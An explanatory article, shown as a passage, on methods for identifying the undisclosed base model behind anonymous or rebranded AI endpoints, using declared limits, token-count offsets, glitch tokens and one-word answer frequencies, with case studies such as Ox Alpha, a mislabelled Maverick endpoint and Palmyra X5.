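These results show that the records were mostly truthful. As Xi acknowledges, they do not show how often the method would name the right model, because the comparison started from the known identity and tested whether that model's settings fitted the record. Someone facing an anonymous model also has to find out how many other models fit. This is a serious problem even within the sample, where models from different companies declared the same context window. Quasar Alpha, from OpenAI, and Hunter Alpha, from Xiaomi, both declared exactly 1,048,576 tokens. Polaris Alpha and Healer Alpha, from the same two companies, both declared 262,144. In most of the ten cases, the platform's record had also partly or fully revealed the identity, so the sample may over-represent vendors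 that were not trying hard to hide it.

Settings are even harder to match for a derivative, because its vendor chooses them. Composer 2 accepts up to 200,000 tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026), but VentureBeat gives the window of its base, Kimi K2.5, as 256,000. An investigator who insisted on an exact match would have ruled out the true base. GLM-5, one of the two other candidates that Cursor considered, has a window of exactly 200,000 tokens, and it scored closer to Composer 2 than Kimi K2.5 did on all three coding benchmarks in Cursor's report. An investigator using either clue would therefore have favoured GLM-5 over the true base.

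A vendor can lower a limit or switch off image input with a simple change to the service, so an investigator learns very little when a product has fewer capabilities than a candidate base model. Adding image input to a text-only base, or greatly extending its context window, usually takes further training and sometimes new components, so if the product can do more than a candidate, that is evidence against the candidate, though this does not exclude it. Testing the product is safer than relying on the vendor's stated capabilities, because a vendor can declare a capability that the service lacks or omit one that it has.

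### When the settings are not enough

Some settings are shared by too many models to identify the base. Xi declined to name the model behind Aurora, an anonymous release with a 128,000-token context window, because that size was common at the time.

Xi had slightly more evidence about Big Pickle, an anonymous model on the coding service OpenCode Zen. Its record listed a 200,000-token context window, which matched Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 has a million-token window, so it fitted only if the settings had changed since launch. Guesses that the model came from Anthropic's Claude family were inconclusive. On 24 August 2026, Xi recorded GLM-5 or GLM-5.1 as the most consistent answer, with low to medium confidence.

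The dates are another reason for caution, because Big Pickle first appeared on 18 November 2025 and Zhipu AI did not release GLM-5 until 2026. If the guess is right, either Big Pickle began as a very early preview of GLM-5 or its operator later switched the model behind the name. The context window doesn't show which happened, and without usable token counts Xi could not take the identification further. As of 28 August 2026, Big Pickle's operator had still not named the model.

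## What can token counts reveal?

Token counts are some of the easiest evidence for an outsider to collect when an endpoint returns usable ones, which Big Pickle's does not. The counts depend on the tokenizer, which is much harder to change than a model's name or declared limits because the model was trained on that tokenizer's tokens. Most derivatives therefore keep their base's tokenizer.

### Why the same text costs different numbers of tokens

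A tokenizer uses a *vocabulary*, a fixed list of numbered strings. According to Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026), GPT-5's vocabulary lists " the" as 290 and " token" as 6602, both with a leading space, so the model receives the two words as 290, 6602. The developer fixes the list before training the model and tries to choose strings that encode a sample of text in as few tokens as possible.

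The usual way to choose them is *byte-pair encoding*. It starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the sample, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and counts again, treating that pair as one unit. In English, "t" and "h" join early, and "the" follows soon after. The process stops when the vocabulary reaches the planned size. To split a new text, the tokenizer repeats the same joins in the same order.

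Developers who use different samples get different joins. For example, a sample with a lot of Chinese produces entries for whole Chinese words, while a mostly English sample leaves them in pieces. Developers also set some rules by hand, such as how many digits one token can hold. In February 2026, the blogger davedean used these differences to investigate Pony Alpha, an anonymous model on OpenRouter (*Identifying Pony Alpha*, 2026). The table shows eight of the 17 strings in that test.

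| Text | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, world! | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Eight Chinese characters | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| An end-of-text marker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| GLM's two opening markers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
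| DeepSeek's opening marker | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

The 15 digits separate the tokenizers well. Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit, while the counts for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 are consistent with groups of three digits. The last three rows use *special markers*, strings that a developer reserves to mark where a text or a speaker's turn begins or ends. A tokenizer that reserves a marker counts it as one token, and any other tokenizer splits it like ordinary text.

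GLM-4's tokenizer matched Pony Alpha's token counts on 16 of the 17 strings, Qwen2.5's on 11, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's on 10 each. Six of the strings had the same count under all four tokenizers, which raised every score by six. On the other 11 strings, GLM-4's tokenizer matched 10, Qwen2.5's matched 5, and the other two matched 4 each. davedean correctly guessed that the model was the forthcoming GLM-5.

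The emoji was the exception, which davedean took as a sign that Zhipu AI had updated its tokenizer. That is a convenient explanation for the one contrary result, though it fits what Pony Alpha turned out to be. The identification relied heavily on the markers, but one correct guess among four candidate tokenizers is weak evidence that they are reliable. A service may also strip reserved markers from customers' messages or treat them as ordinary characters, which would make their token counts misleading.

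### The constant offset

An endpoint's count covers more than the customer's text. The vendor's hidden instructions and the markers around each message also cost tokens, and an outsider can't see how many. Write T(x) for the number of tokens in a text x, s for everything the service adds, and u for the customer's text. If the service adds the same material every time, the endpoint reports

N(u) = T(s) + T(u).

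Subtracting one count from another removes the unknown part. In davedean's example, "Hello" returns a count of 2,014 and "Hello elephant" returns 2,018, so the extra word added four tokens. The investigator can then check which candidates' tokenizers also split that word into four tokens. This works well for open base models because developers who publish weights normally publish the tokenizer too, and anyone can run it. It doesn't work for every closed model. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of how much more text costs in African languages, left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini because neither company has published its tokenizer. Their services return a count but don't show how they split the text.

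For such models, an investigator can compare two endpoints instead. Suppose both use the same tokenizer but add different hidden material, s₁ and s₂. Then for any text u,

N₁(u) − N₂(u) = [T(s₁) + T(u)] − [T(s₂) + T(u)] = T(s₁) − T(s₂).

Subtracting the public endpoint's token count from Clausewright's count for the same text cancels the customer's tokens. The difference, called the *token-count offset*, must therefore be the same for a greeting as for a whole contract. Suppose Clausewright adds 400 hidden tokens and a public endpoint for its base model adds 20. They would report 430 and 50 tokens for a 30-token clause, and 1,300 and 920 for a 900-token contract, so the offset is 380 in both cases.

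Xi sets out this argument formally and lists its assumptions. The tokenizer must always split a given text in the same way, and the endpoint must report true counts, although a vendor can forge them. The hidden material must not vary with the question. No token may span the boundary between the hidden material and the customer's text. If the hidden material ended in a space and the customer's text began with "the", GPT-5's tokenizer could join the two into a single token (290), and the counts would no longer add up. A marker between the hidden material and the customer's text prevents this.

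When the offset varies from text to text, either the tokenizers differ or one of these assumptions is false. Xi treats any of these explanations as a reason to reject the idea that the same model is behind both endpoints, which is too strict for many commercial products. If Clausewright looked up similar contracts and inserted them before each question, its offset from its base model would vary even though it was fine-tuned from that model.

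A constant offset between two models' token counts doesn't prove that their tokenizers are the same, because a count doesn't show where the text was split. Pickled ML gives the example of "Queue", which one tokenizer might split into Q, ue and ue and another into Qu, e and ue. Both report three tokens. Two vocabularies may also differ only in entries that none of the test texts contain. Xi therefore offers no proof of a match, but observed that false matches became rare once the texts were long and varied enough.

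### Ox Alpha

The best-documented use of the test began on 20 August 2026, when Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a maker's name. People in China had two main suspects, according to *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One was Xiaomi, which had tested an earlier model on OpenRouter under a codename. Ox Alpha also reportedly made a tokenizer error typical of Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5. The other was Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM.

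By the next day, someone had run 11 tokenizer tests on ten models. Ox Alpha matched GLM on all 11 and matched no other company's model on more than four. In a test with numbers, DeepSeek used 98 tokens, while GLM and Ox Alpha both used 29.

An independent researcher, Ben Davis, published more tests the same day. 李, in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, reports that Davis compared Ox Alpha with GLM-5.3 on 25 prompts and that Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher each time. Each of Davis's four test videos also used the same number of tokens on Ox Alpha as on GLM-5V-Turbo, a Zhipu AI model that accepts video. Both used about 147 tokens per second of video, whatever the frame rate. MiMo v2.5, Qwen 3.8 Max and an older GLM model counted video differently.

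Ox Alpha also refused audio in the same way as GLM-5V, whereas the other suspect, MiMo v2.5, accepts it. Davis put the chance that Ox Alpha was a GLM-5 at 99%. The video counts are useful because they come from separate software that samples and resizes frames before the model receives them. But a company can reuse that software with a new model, just as it can reuse a tokenizer.

The 75 extra tokens, which helped people identify Ox Alpha, probably come from its hidden prompt. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, published by the search-marketing company DEJAN, includes what appears to be that prompt. It tells the model to call itself "ox-alpha", made by an undisclosed organization, and its 56 words plus punctuation could well come to about 75 tokens.

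Declared limits had already narrowed the candidates in OpenRouter's catalogue from 422 models to six. On 23 August, Xi ran a stricter test, comparing token counts on three short questions and on a set of 20 texts in Chinese and English. The table shows how many more tokens Ox Alpha reported than each of five other models.

| Compared with | Three short questions | Full set of texts |
|---|---|---|
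| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

On the short questions alone, all five models look related, if we ignore Kimi K3's difference of two tokens. Step-3.7-Flash, from another company, even had the same offset as the GLM models. The full set exposed the three false matches. It also ruled out the models Xi tried from the Ernie, Qwen and MiMo lines, which counted against the Xiaomi theory. Short questions are a poor test because they contain few tokens, so two tokenizers have few chances to produce different counts.

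Real endpoints can return different token counts for the same text. In another run of 16 texts, one text's count on Ox Alpha was 105 tokens the first time and 20 the second, while its count on GLM stayed at 30. The first Ox Alpha count fits the offset of 75, but the second is smaller than the offset alone, so it makes no sense as a count of the text plus a hidden prompt. Xi excluded the text under a rule that drops any text whose count on the target changes between identical requests. The rule is reasonable provided the tester applies it before seeing which candidate it helps.

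Token counts could not distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, so Xi chose the 5.3 line based on the declared settings. A larger community investigation by Shrey, which Xi credits with first reporting the constant offset, used 44 strings and more than 600 requests. Shrey also traced the model to the GLM-5 generation, but then wrongly concluded from the model's knowledge of recent events that it was GLM-5 itself.

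Within a week of the launch, Zhipu AI confirmed that it had developed Ox Alpha. It was releasing the model as GLM-5.3-Flash, the first in the GLM-5 series built to handle several kinds of input, as Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* reported on 27 August. The same day, Xi sent four of the old test texts to GLM-5.3-Flash and compared the token counts with those saved from Ox Alpha.

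| Text | Ox Alpha, 23 August | GLM-5.3-Flash, 27 August | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about identity, Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Question about identity, English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Longer text, Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Longer text, English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The GLM-5.3-Flash token counts were the same through OpenRouter and through Zhipu AI's own service, so OpenRouter had not altered them. The whole investigation took about a hundred requests, which would have cost a few cents at the price later charged for GLM-5.3-Flash.

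### The right developer, but not a parent

The counts had led to the right company and generation but had not identified a parent, since GLM-5.3-Flash combines an existing tokenizer with a new architecture. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka compares the model with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights, while GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. Most of its attention layers (the parts that relate each token to the others) follow a design from Moonshot's Kimi models, and the paths between layers follow one from DeepSeek V4. It also has a built-in component for images. Zhipu AI could not simply have loaded GLM-5.2's weights into this network and continued training, because most of those weights have no matching place in it.

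The counts can't show whether Zhipu AI reused some small part of an old model or trained the new model on an old one's answers. Repeated independent measurements of 75 don't help either, since they all measure the same property of the same service.

For a product like Clausewright, facts about the company make a match more informative. Zhipu AI had the money and staff to train a new network around an old vocabulary, but a small legal software company probably doesn't. If its product splits text exactly as Qwen2.5 does, by far the most likely reason is that the company downloaded a Qwen model. Several sizes and variants of Qwen2.5 would still fit, so the match identifies only the model family.

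A mismatch can be more decisive than a match. A language model has a row of weights for every entry in its vocabulary, and a new tokenizer would point to the wrong rows. A vendor can add a few entries, or replace the vocabulary and retrain the model to use the new one, but few have a reason to replace it. If Clausewright's token counts on plain text clearly don't match those from Llama 3's tokenizer, and its hidden prompt is constant, Llama 3 is probably not the base.

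### A test on unseen pairs

Ox Alpha is one case, and people wrote about it partly because the method worked. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested the method on 24 pairs of OpenRouter endpoints. Half of the pairs matched models from the same named family, such as two sizes of Gemma, and half matched models from different families. Chen used 12 pairs to set a pass mark, then applied it unchanged to the 12 held-out pairs.

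For each pair, Chen sent the same 30 texts to both endpoints and subtracted one token count from the other. The score is the share of texts that had the most common difference. A pair scores 1 if the difference is the same for every text. If the counts differed by 12 tokens for 24 of the 30 texts, the score would be 0.8. Chen ran every pair three times and averaged the scores.

| Pair | Used for | Score |
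|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 | Setting the pass mark | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | Setting the pass mark | 1.00 |
| Ministral 3B and 8B | Setting the pass mark | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B and 35B | Setting the pass mark | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 235B and 30B | Setting the pass mark | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | Setting the pass mark | 0.79 |
| Six pairs from different families | Setting the pass mark | 0.27 to 0.53 |
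| Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B | Holdout | 0.54 |
| Later versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | Holdout | 0.43 |

The first 12 pairs separated perfectly, and Chen set the pass mark at 0.725. However, only six of the 12 holdout pairs gave enough counts to score. In three of the other six, one model hit the account's limit on requests per minute. In another, the account's data policy blocked the connection. In the remaining two, Google's Gemini models answered without reporting input tokens. Only 16% of the holdout responses lacked a count, but this ruled out half the pairs because Chen required all three runs of a pair to be nearly complete.

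Four of the six remaining pairs were from the same family. The method found two of these, a pair of Qwen3.6 models and the "thinking" and "instruct" versions of one Qwen3-VL model, but missed the Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek pairs in the table. It correctly rejected both pairs from different families. Six pairs are too few to give a reliable error rate. Chen's 95% intervals are 15% to 85% for the share of related pairs found and 34% to 100% for the share of unrelated pairs rejected.

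Lowering the pass mark would not have fixed the method, because the Qwen3.8 pair scored only about 0.01 above the highest unrelated pair, and the DeepSeek pair scored below some unrelated ones. Chen suggests that the developers may have changed the tokenizer or the hidden wrapping between models, or that OpenRouter may have sent requests to different hosts, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

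Factors other than the tokenizer can affect token counts. The Qwen3 pair scored a perfect 1 in two runs but 0.67 in the third. A tokenizer does not change between runs, so something else in the service must have. Xi's rule, which requires exactly the same offset on every text, would have rejected the Qwen3 pair in the third run, as well as the Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek pairs.

Chen warns that the paper's labels also need care, because they come from the names companies give their models, not from any record of weights. The first pair in the table, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2, got a perfect score and counted as a success, yet Raschka found their networks to be very different. So "two of four relatives found" means two of four pairs of models with the same family name. Chen considers a high score compelling evidence for the narrower claim that two endpoints use the same tokenizer and a stable wrapping.

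Neither study compared a branded product with the open model it was fine-tuned from, which is the comparison that matters most for Clausewright. Xi says the method should carry over, but gives no example. The method may work better there than in Chen's holdout, because a fine-tuned model is more likely to keep its parent's tokenizer than sibling models are to share one. An investigator can also run the candidate's tokenizer locally, which removes one of the two unreliable services from the comparison.

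Repeated measurements can also reveal when a vendor changes models. Xi simulated this with an endpoint that kept the label GLM-5.3 but switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The offset from saved GLM-5.3 counts was 0 on all five texts before the switch and ranged from −7 to 23 afterwards. If the vendor had only edited the hidden prompt, the offset would have changed by the same amount on every text. A switch from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.2 would not make the offset vary between texts, since the two models share a tokenizer.

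### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Token counts depend only on the vocabulary, but a few odd tokens can trigger behaviour that depends on the weights. A developer may build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so that some strings have their own token but hardly ever appear in training. Land and Bartolo (2024) study these *under-trained* or "glitch" tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found that such tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. For example, some GPT-3 models answered "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp".

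A possible explanation is that training barely changed the weights for these tokens, so they are still close to their random starting values. A fine-tune would then inherit its base model's mistakes, while separately trained models would make different mistakes because they started from different values.

*Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct*, a 2023 post, tested this on OpenAI's models. The author asked each fine-tuned "Instruct" model to repeat the string, recorded its most probable first token, and then looked up that token's probability under each of five base models. The table shows the five cases in which one base model stood out.

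| Fine-tuned model | First token | Matching base | Probability from that base | Highest from another base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | Re | ada | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | An | babbage | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | Go | curie | 2.79% | 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | dis | code-davinci-002 | 32.0% | 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | dist | code-davinci-002 | 32.7% | 0.06% |

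The last three results are striking because the matching base was hundreds of times as likely as any other to produce the token. The first result is weaker, since a ratio of 1.5 on a single token could easily be luck, and a random guess among five candidates is right one time in five. For two more models, text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, no base stood out. The author also worded the question differently for different models, and so could have chosen wordings that happened to work. One commenter praised the experiment but asked for error rates on models of known origin, which the post does not give.

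Still, this evidence differs in kind from a token count. GPT-3 came in several sizes with one vocabulary, so token counts could not have separated ada from curie, but the answers to a glitch token did. The method also suits a search for an open base, because the investigator needs only text from the hidden model and can compute the probabilities on downloaded candidates.

A model's list of glitch tokens mostly reflects its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found that Phi-2 and GPT-J 6B, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, share many of GPT-2's under-trained tokens, although they come from other developers. They also tested glitch tokens from open models on OpenAI's closed models with the same tokenizer, and all of those models failed on many of them. So if a hidden model fails on a known glitch token, that suggests which tokenizer it uses, while the particular wrong word it outputs may suggest which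 base model it was fine-tuned from.

Some models have very few under-trained tokens to work with. GPT-NeoX 20B is one, probably because its developers used the same text for the tokenizer and the model. A vendor can also patch a model so that it no longer responds oddly to these tokens. By 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins had noted that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. Less than two weeks earlier, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a social media thread, had described using ChatGPT's answers to link it to other models.

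A base model's developer can also use under-trained tokens to mark its model. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained four models of about 7 billion weights to answer one secret string of these tokens with another, and all four learned to do so. Fine-tuning the marked Llama 2 model on each of four other datasets did not erase the response, probably because ordinary training data almost never contains those tokens. However, 5.6% of random strings also triggered the response in the Llama 2 model, compared with none in two of the others. A developer can use this method to recognise its own model in someone else's product, but only if it trained the model to give the response before publishing the weights. The method won't help with Clausewright unless Alibaba did that with Qwen2.5.

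## Can a model be recognised from how often it gives each short answer?

Glitch tokens can reveal a model's base, but some models have very few of them. Ordinary questions can also reveal differences in the weights. If Clausewright answers "47" to seven in ten requests for a random number, an investigator can check which candidate bases do the same. A single answer is weak evidence, so researchers ask many short questions, usually several times each, and compare how often each answer appears.

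### Why a model has favourites

When a user asks for a random number, the service picks a token according to the model's probabilities, which need not be equal for all numbers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

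Nearly all models share many of the same favourite answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 one-word questions to 105 models, generally eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree", and "serendipity" made up 46% of those to "Pick a word". The models were not simply choosing common words. "Serendipity" ranked 113th among the 122 different answers to "Pick a word" by how often it occurs in ordinary text. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but made up only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables.

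Parikh compared successive checkpoints from three open training projects and found that models moved most towards the shared answers during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Later stages changed little. If a company starts from a finished chat model, as Clausewright's maker did, its model therefore inherits most of that model's favourite answers. Contracts contain few questions about trees or colours, so light training on them may leave those favourites nearly unchanged. A company that starts from a model with only pretraining probably adds many of the favourites itself, so they would reveal less about the base.

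The most useful answers for identifying a model's base are the less common ones it repeats, such as "petrichor" where most models answer "lavender". Answers that every model gives, such as "oak", can't distinguish one base from another. Parikh found that models from one family share particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to avoid common ones would predict. This showed up only when Parikh pooled related models by family, since eight answers per question gave too little evidence to establish it for any single pair.

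### Comparing two sets of answers

An earlier method compares longer answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from a trusted copy of a model and another from the endpoint they want to check. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions where both have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers should match across the sets about as often as within them. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

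(average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

The measured difference between two sets of answers from the same model should be close to zero. To check whether a larger difference could be due to chance, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the difference each time.

The test detected quantized or otherwise altered copies in a median of 77.4% of trials, using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 answered differently from Meta's published weights.

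This test is too sensitive to identify a base model. It detected a light fine-tune of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 examples. Any derivative is likely to fail such a test against its own base, so failing doesn't rule out descent from that base. The size of the difference between two models' answers is more useful. Among 13 models, Gao and colleagues found that models from one family usually gave more similar answers than models of similar size from different families. In a version of the test that compares characters, they detected every swap between models except some within the Llama family, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, where the test detected the swap 75% of the time.

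How a model is hosted can obscure these differences. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same statistic can be quite large between honest deployments of one model. It also found that the test usually detected quantized copies of smaller models only about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate.

For one-word answers, an investigator can compare the frequencies directly. The usual measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let p and q be the two lists of answer frequencies, and let m be their average, (p + q)/2. Then

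JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The divergence is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two models have no answers in common. Suppose Clausewright answers "heads" to 80% of requests for a coin flip and a candidate base answers "heads" to 50%. Then p = (0.8, 0.2), q = (0.5, 0.5) and m = (0.65, 0.35). The first sum is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.35), or about 0.078. The second is about 0.068, so the divergence, which is the average of the two, is about 0.073. If another candidate answered "heads" only 10% of the time, its divergence from Clausewright would be about 0.40.

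### Bruckner's census of 165 models

In July 2026, Bruckner used this measure on 165 models available through OpenRouter. He gave them ten tasks, including choosing a number, a letter, a colour, an animal or a city, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Each of the 40 combinations of task and language is a probe cell. Most models answered each cell 30 times, and the census cost $34.44. The distance between two models is their average divergence over the 40 cells.

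Bruckner first tested verification by splitting each model's answers into two halves. Halves from the same model differed because the samples were small, but their median distance was 0.140, compared with 0.463 for halves from different models. A tester accepts a claimed identity if the distance is below some threshold. Lowering the threshold means rejecting more true claims but accepting fewer false ones. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3%. This *equal error rate* was 10.6% with eight randomly chosen cells and 23.3% with one.

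In a search of the whole list, the same threshold would on average also match a model to about 12 of the other 164.

Comparing two halves of one collection is also an easy test. When Bruckner compared the same model on two different hosts, the median distance rose to 0.227. A random pair of halves from one model was closer than a pair from different models 97% of the time, but this fell to 88% when the model's two samples came from different hosts. Ten of the 34 host pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

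Identifying a model's family was much harder. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour among the other models. This gave the right family for 59.5% of the 163 models that had a relative in the census, compared with 18.4% by chance. The table shows the families with at least eight models.

| Family | Models | Members assigned correctly | Assignments to this family that were correct |
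|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30 | 73% | 50% |
| GPT | 21 | 90% | 70% |
| Mixed other companies | 17 | 6% | 20% |
| Mistral | 16 | 81% | 87% |
| Claude | 12 | 58% | 54% |
| GLM | 12 | 83% | 100% |
| Llama | 12 | 58% | 88% |
| Gemini | 11 | 55% | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 75% | 46% |

Every model whose nearest neighbour was a GLM model belonged to the GLM family, but only half of those nearest to a Qwen model belonged to the Qwen family. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and inclusionAI's Ling-2.6-1T were both nearest to Qwen models. Some apparent errors may be undocumented derivatives, but the table doesn't show which.

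### Identifying one of 94 known models

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, takes a different approach and asks which known model would have been most likely to give the observed answers. For each of 94 models, Parikh recorded how often it gave each answer to the census questions. The score of model m is the sum, over the new answers, of

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)],

where n is the number of times m gave that answer before, N is the number of recorded answers from m to that question, and V is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The highest score wins. The added 0.1 keeps an answer that a model never gave before from ruling that model out completely.

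Suppose a hidden model answers "petrichor". One candidate gave that answer in all six of its recorded samples and another never did. If V is 20, the fractions are 6.1/8 and 0.1/8, so the answer is 61 times as likely to come from the first candidate. An answer of "oak" would barely change the ranking, because nearly every candidate gives it.

With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method named the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Its accuracy was 54.5% with ten answers and 98.4% with all 96. On 40 questions that every model had answered in full, the likelihood score was right 92% of the time, compared with 76% for matching only each model's most common answers and 65% for Jensen–Shannon divergence. Matching only the most common answers ignores the occasional ones that help to separate similar models. The divergence does poorly here because a single answer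 gives almost no information about how often a model gives each answer.

Parikh also tested the method on another host, querying ten models through DeepInfra under code names. The scorer identified all ten using profiles built from OpenRouter. In a separate test, even a short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

A single long answer can also be enough to identify a model. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked models to write 294 numbers between 1 and 355 in one response. Their classifier picked the right model out of 51 for 92.72% of the test responses. It uses the order of the numbers as well as their frequencies, but it also has to choose from a fixed list.

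### The Llama endpoint that served Gemma

Parikh used the method to check 96 OpenRouter endpoints that between them offered 13 open-weight models. For 92 of the endpoints, the scorer identified the advertised model.

| Claimed model | Best match | Claimed model's rank among 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | Served Gemma 4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
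| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably the claimed model with reasoning turned off |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The Maverick case is convincing because two other kinds of evidence agree with the answers. When Parikh asked the endpoint its name and maker three times, it named Gemma 4 and Google DeepMind twice. Two other Maverick endpoints named Llama and Meta every time. Three test messages came to 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same as on Gemma 4's own endpoints, but 15, 40 and 21 on Llama 4 Maverick. A fixed hidden prompt could not explain these differences of 5, 3 and 3 tokens, because it would add the same number to every message.

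The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official Maverick release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts on 15 October 2026, and by 20 October the endpoint was no longer on its list.

The Kimi case shows that changing a setting can make one model look like another. Kimi K2.5 can reason before it answers, which changes its answers. The suspect endpoint did not reason. When Parikh turned off reasoning on other Kimi K2.5 endpoints, all three that gave usable answers also matched the older Kimi K2. One-word answers therefore can't establish whether the suspect endpoint served K2, or K2.5 with reasoning turned off. The DeepSeek endpoint's answers only narrowly failed to match DeepSeek's, and its best match changed from a Qwen model to Grok 4.5 in later runs, so the first match is not good evidence that it served Qwen.

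### Recognising a model and naming its parent

Gemma 4 was on Parikh's list, so the endpoint's answers could match a profile of the same model. An unknown derivative has no such profile, so an investigator can identify its parent only if its answers, despite the changed weights, are still closer to the parent's than to any other model's. Parikh's method gets the family right 96.0% of the time from 40 answers, compared with 59.5% for Bruckner's. The gap is largely because Parikh's list includes the tested model, and a scorer that finds the exact model automatically gets its family, while Bruckner left the tested model out. The two studies also used different questions and scores, so this is not the only reason.

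Parikh's method is closed-set, meaning it assumes the model is one of a known list, and Parikh has not tested letting it answer "none of these". A related method, FLIPS, asks models for random sequences of two symbols, and Parikh cites its open-set accuracy as 90%. However, FLIPS treats the same model with a different system prompt or quantization as a separate instance, so it is designed to recognise particular deployments rather than the base models they came from.

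In Bruckner's census, the answers correctly indicated the parent's family for one documented derivative but not for another. Cogito v2.1, whose maker started from a DeepSeek V3 base, had three DeepSeek models as its nearest neighbours, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 is derived from Llama 3.3, but it was closer to Qwen models, at a distance of 0.303, than to any Llama checkpoint.

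A distance of about 0.3 indicated the right family for Cogito but the wrong one for Nemotron, so no threshold on distance alone can separate the two cases. Bruckner attributes the Nemotron result to heavy training after pretraining, which replaced the favourite answers inherited from Llama. Training on answers from Qwen models would have the same effect, but the census does not test the cause.

An investigator looking for Clausewright's parent would have an advantage over both studies because they could download each candidate and run it with the same settings and questions as often as they liked. Only Clausewright's own frequencies would then be uncertain. They would still need Clausewright to answer questions unrelated to contracts, which its maker could prevent.

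### The case of Palmyra X5

The most striking possible match is between Palmyra X5, a closed model from the US company Writer, and Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Writer's *Introducing Palmyra X5* (28 April 2025) presented Palmyra X5 as one of the company's "fully owned models". In both studies, the closest model to it was the instruct version of Qwen3 235B labelled 2507, for July 2025.

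Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, almost the same as the median of 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, and called the two models "distributionally indistinguishable". Parikh used different questions and a different score, and found that each model was the other's nearest neighbour. On a typical question, Qwen3 235B made Palmyra X5's answer about ten times as likely as the next candidate did, a lead of 2.3 natural-log units per question.

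The two studies agree, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one set of questions. But both reached Palmyra X5 through OpenRouter, so a peculiarity of that service could still explain it. According to OpenRouter's *Writer* listing, OpenRouter forwards every request to a single host, so a switch between hosts is probably not the explanation.

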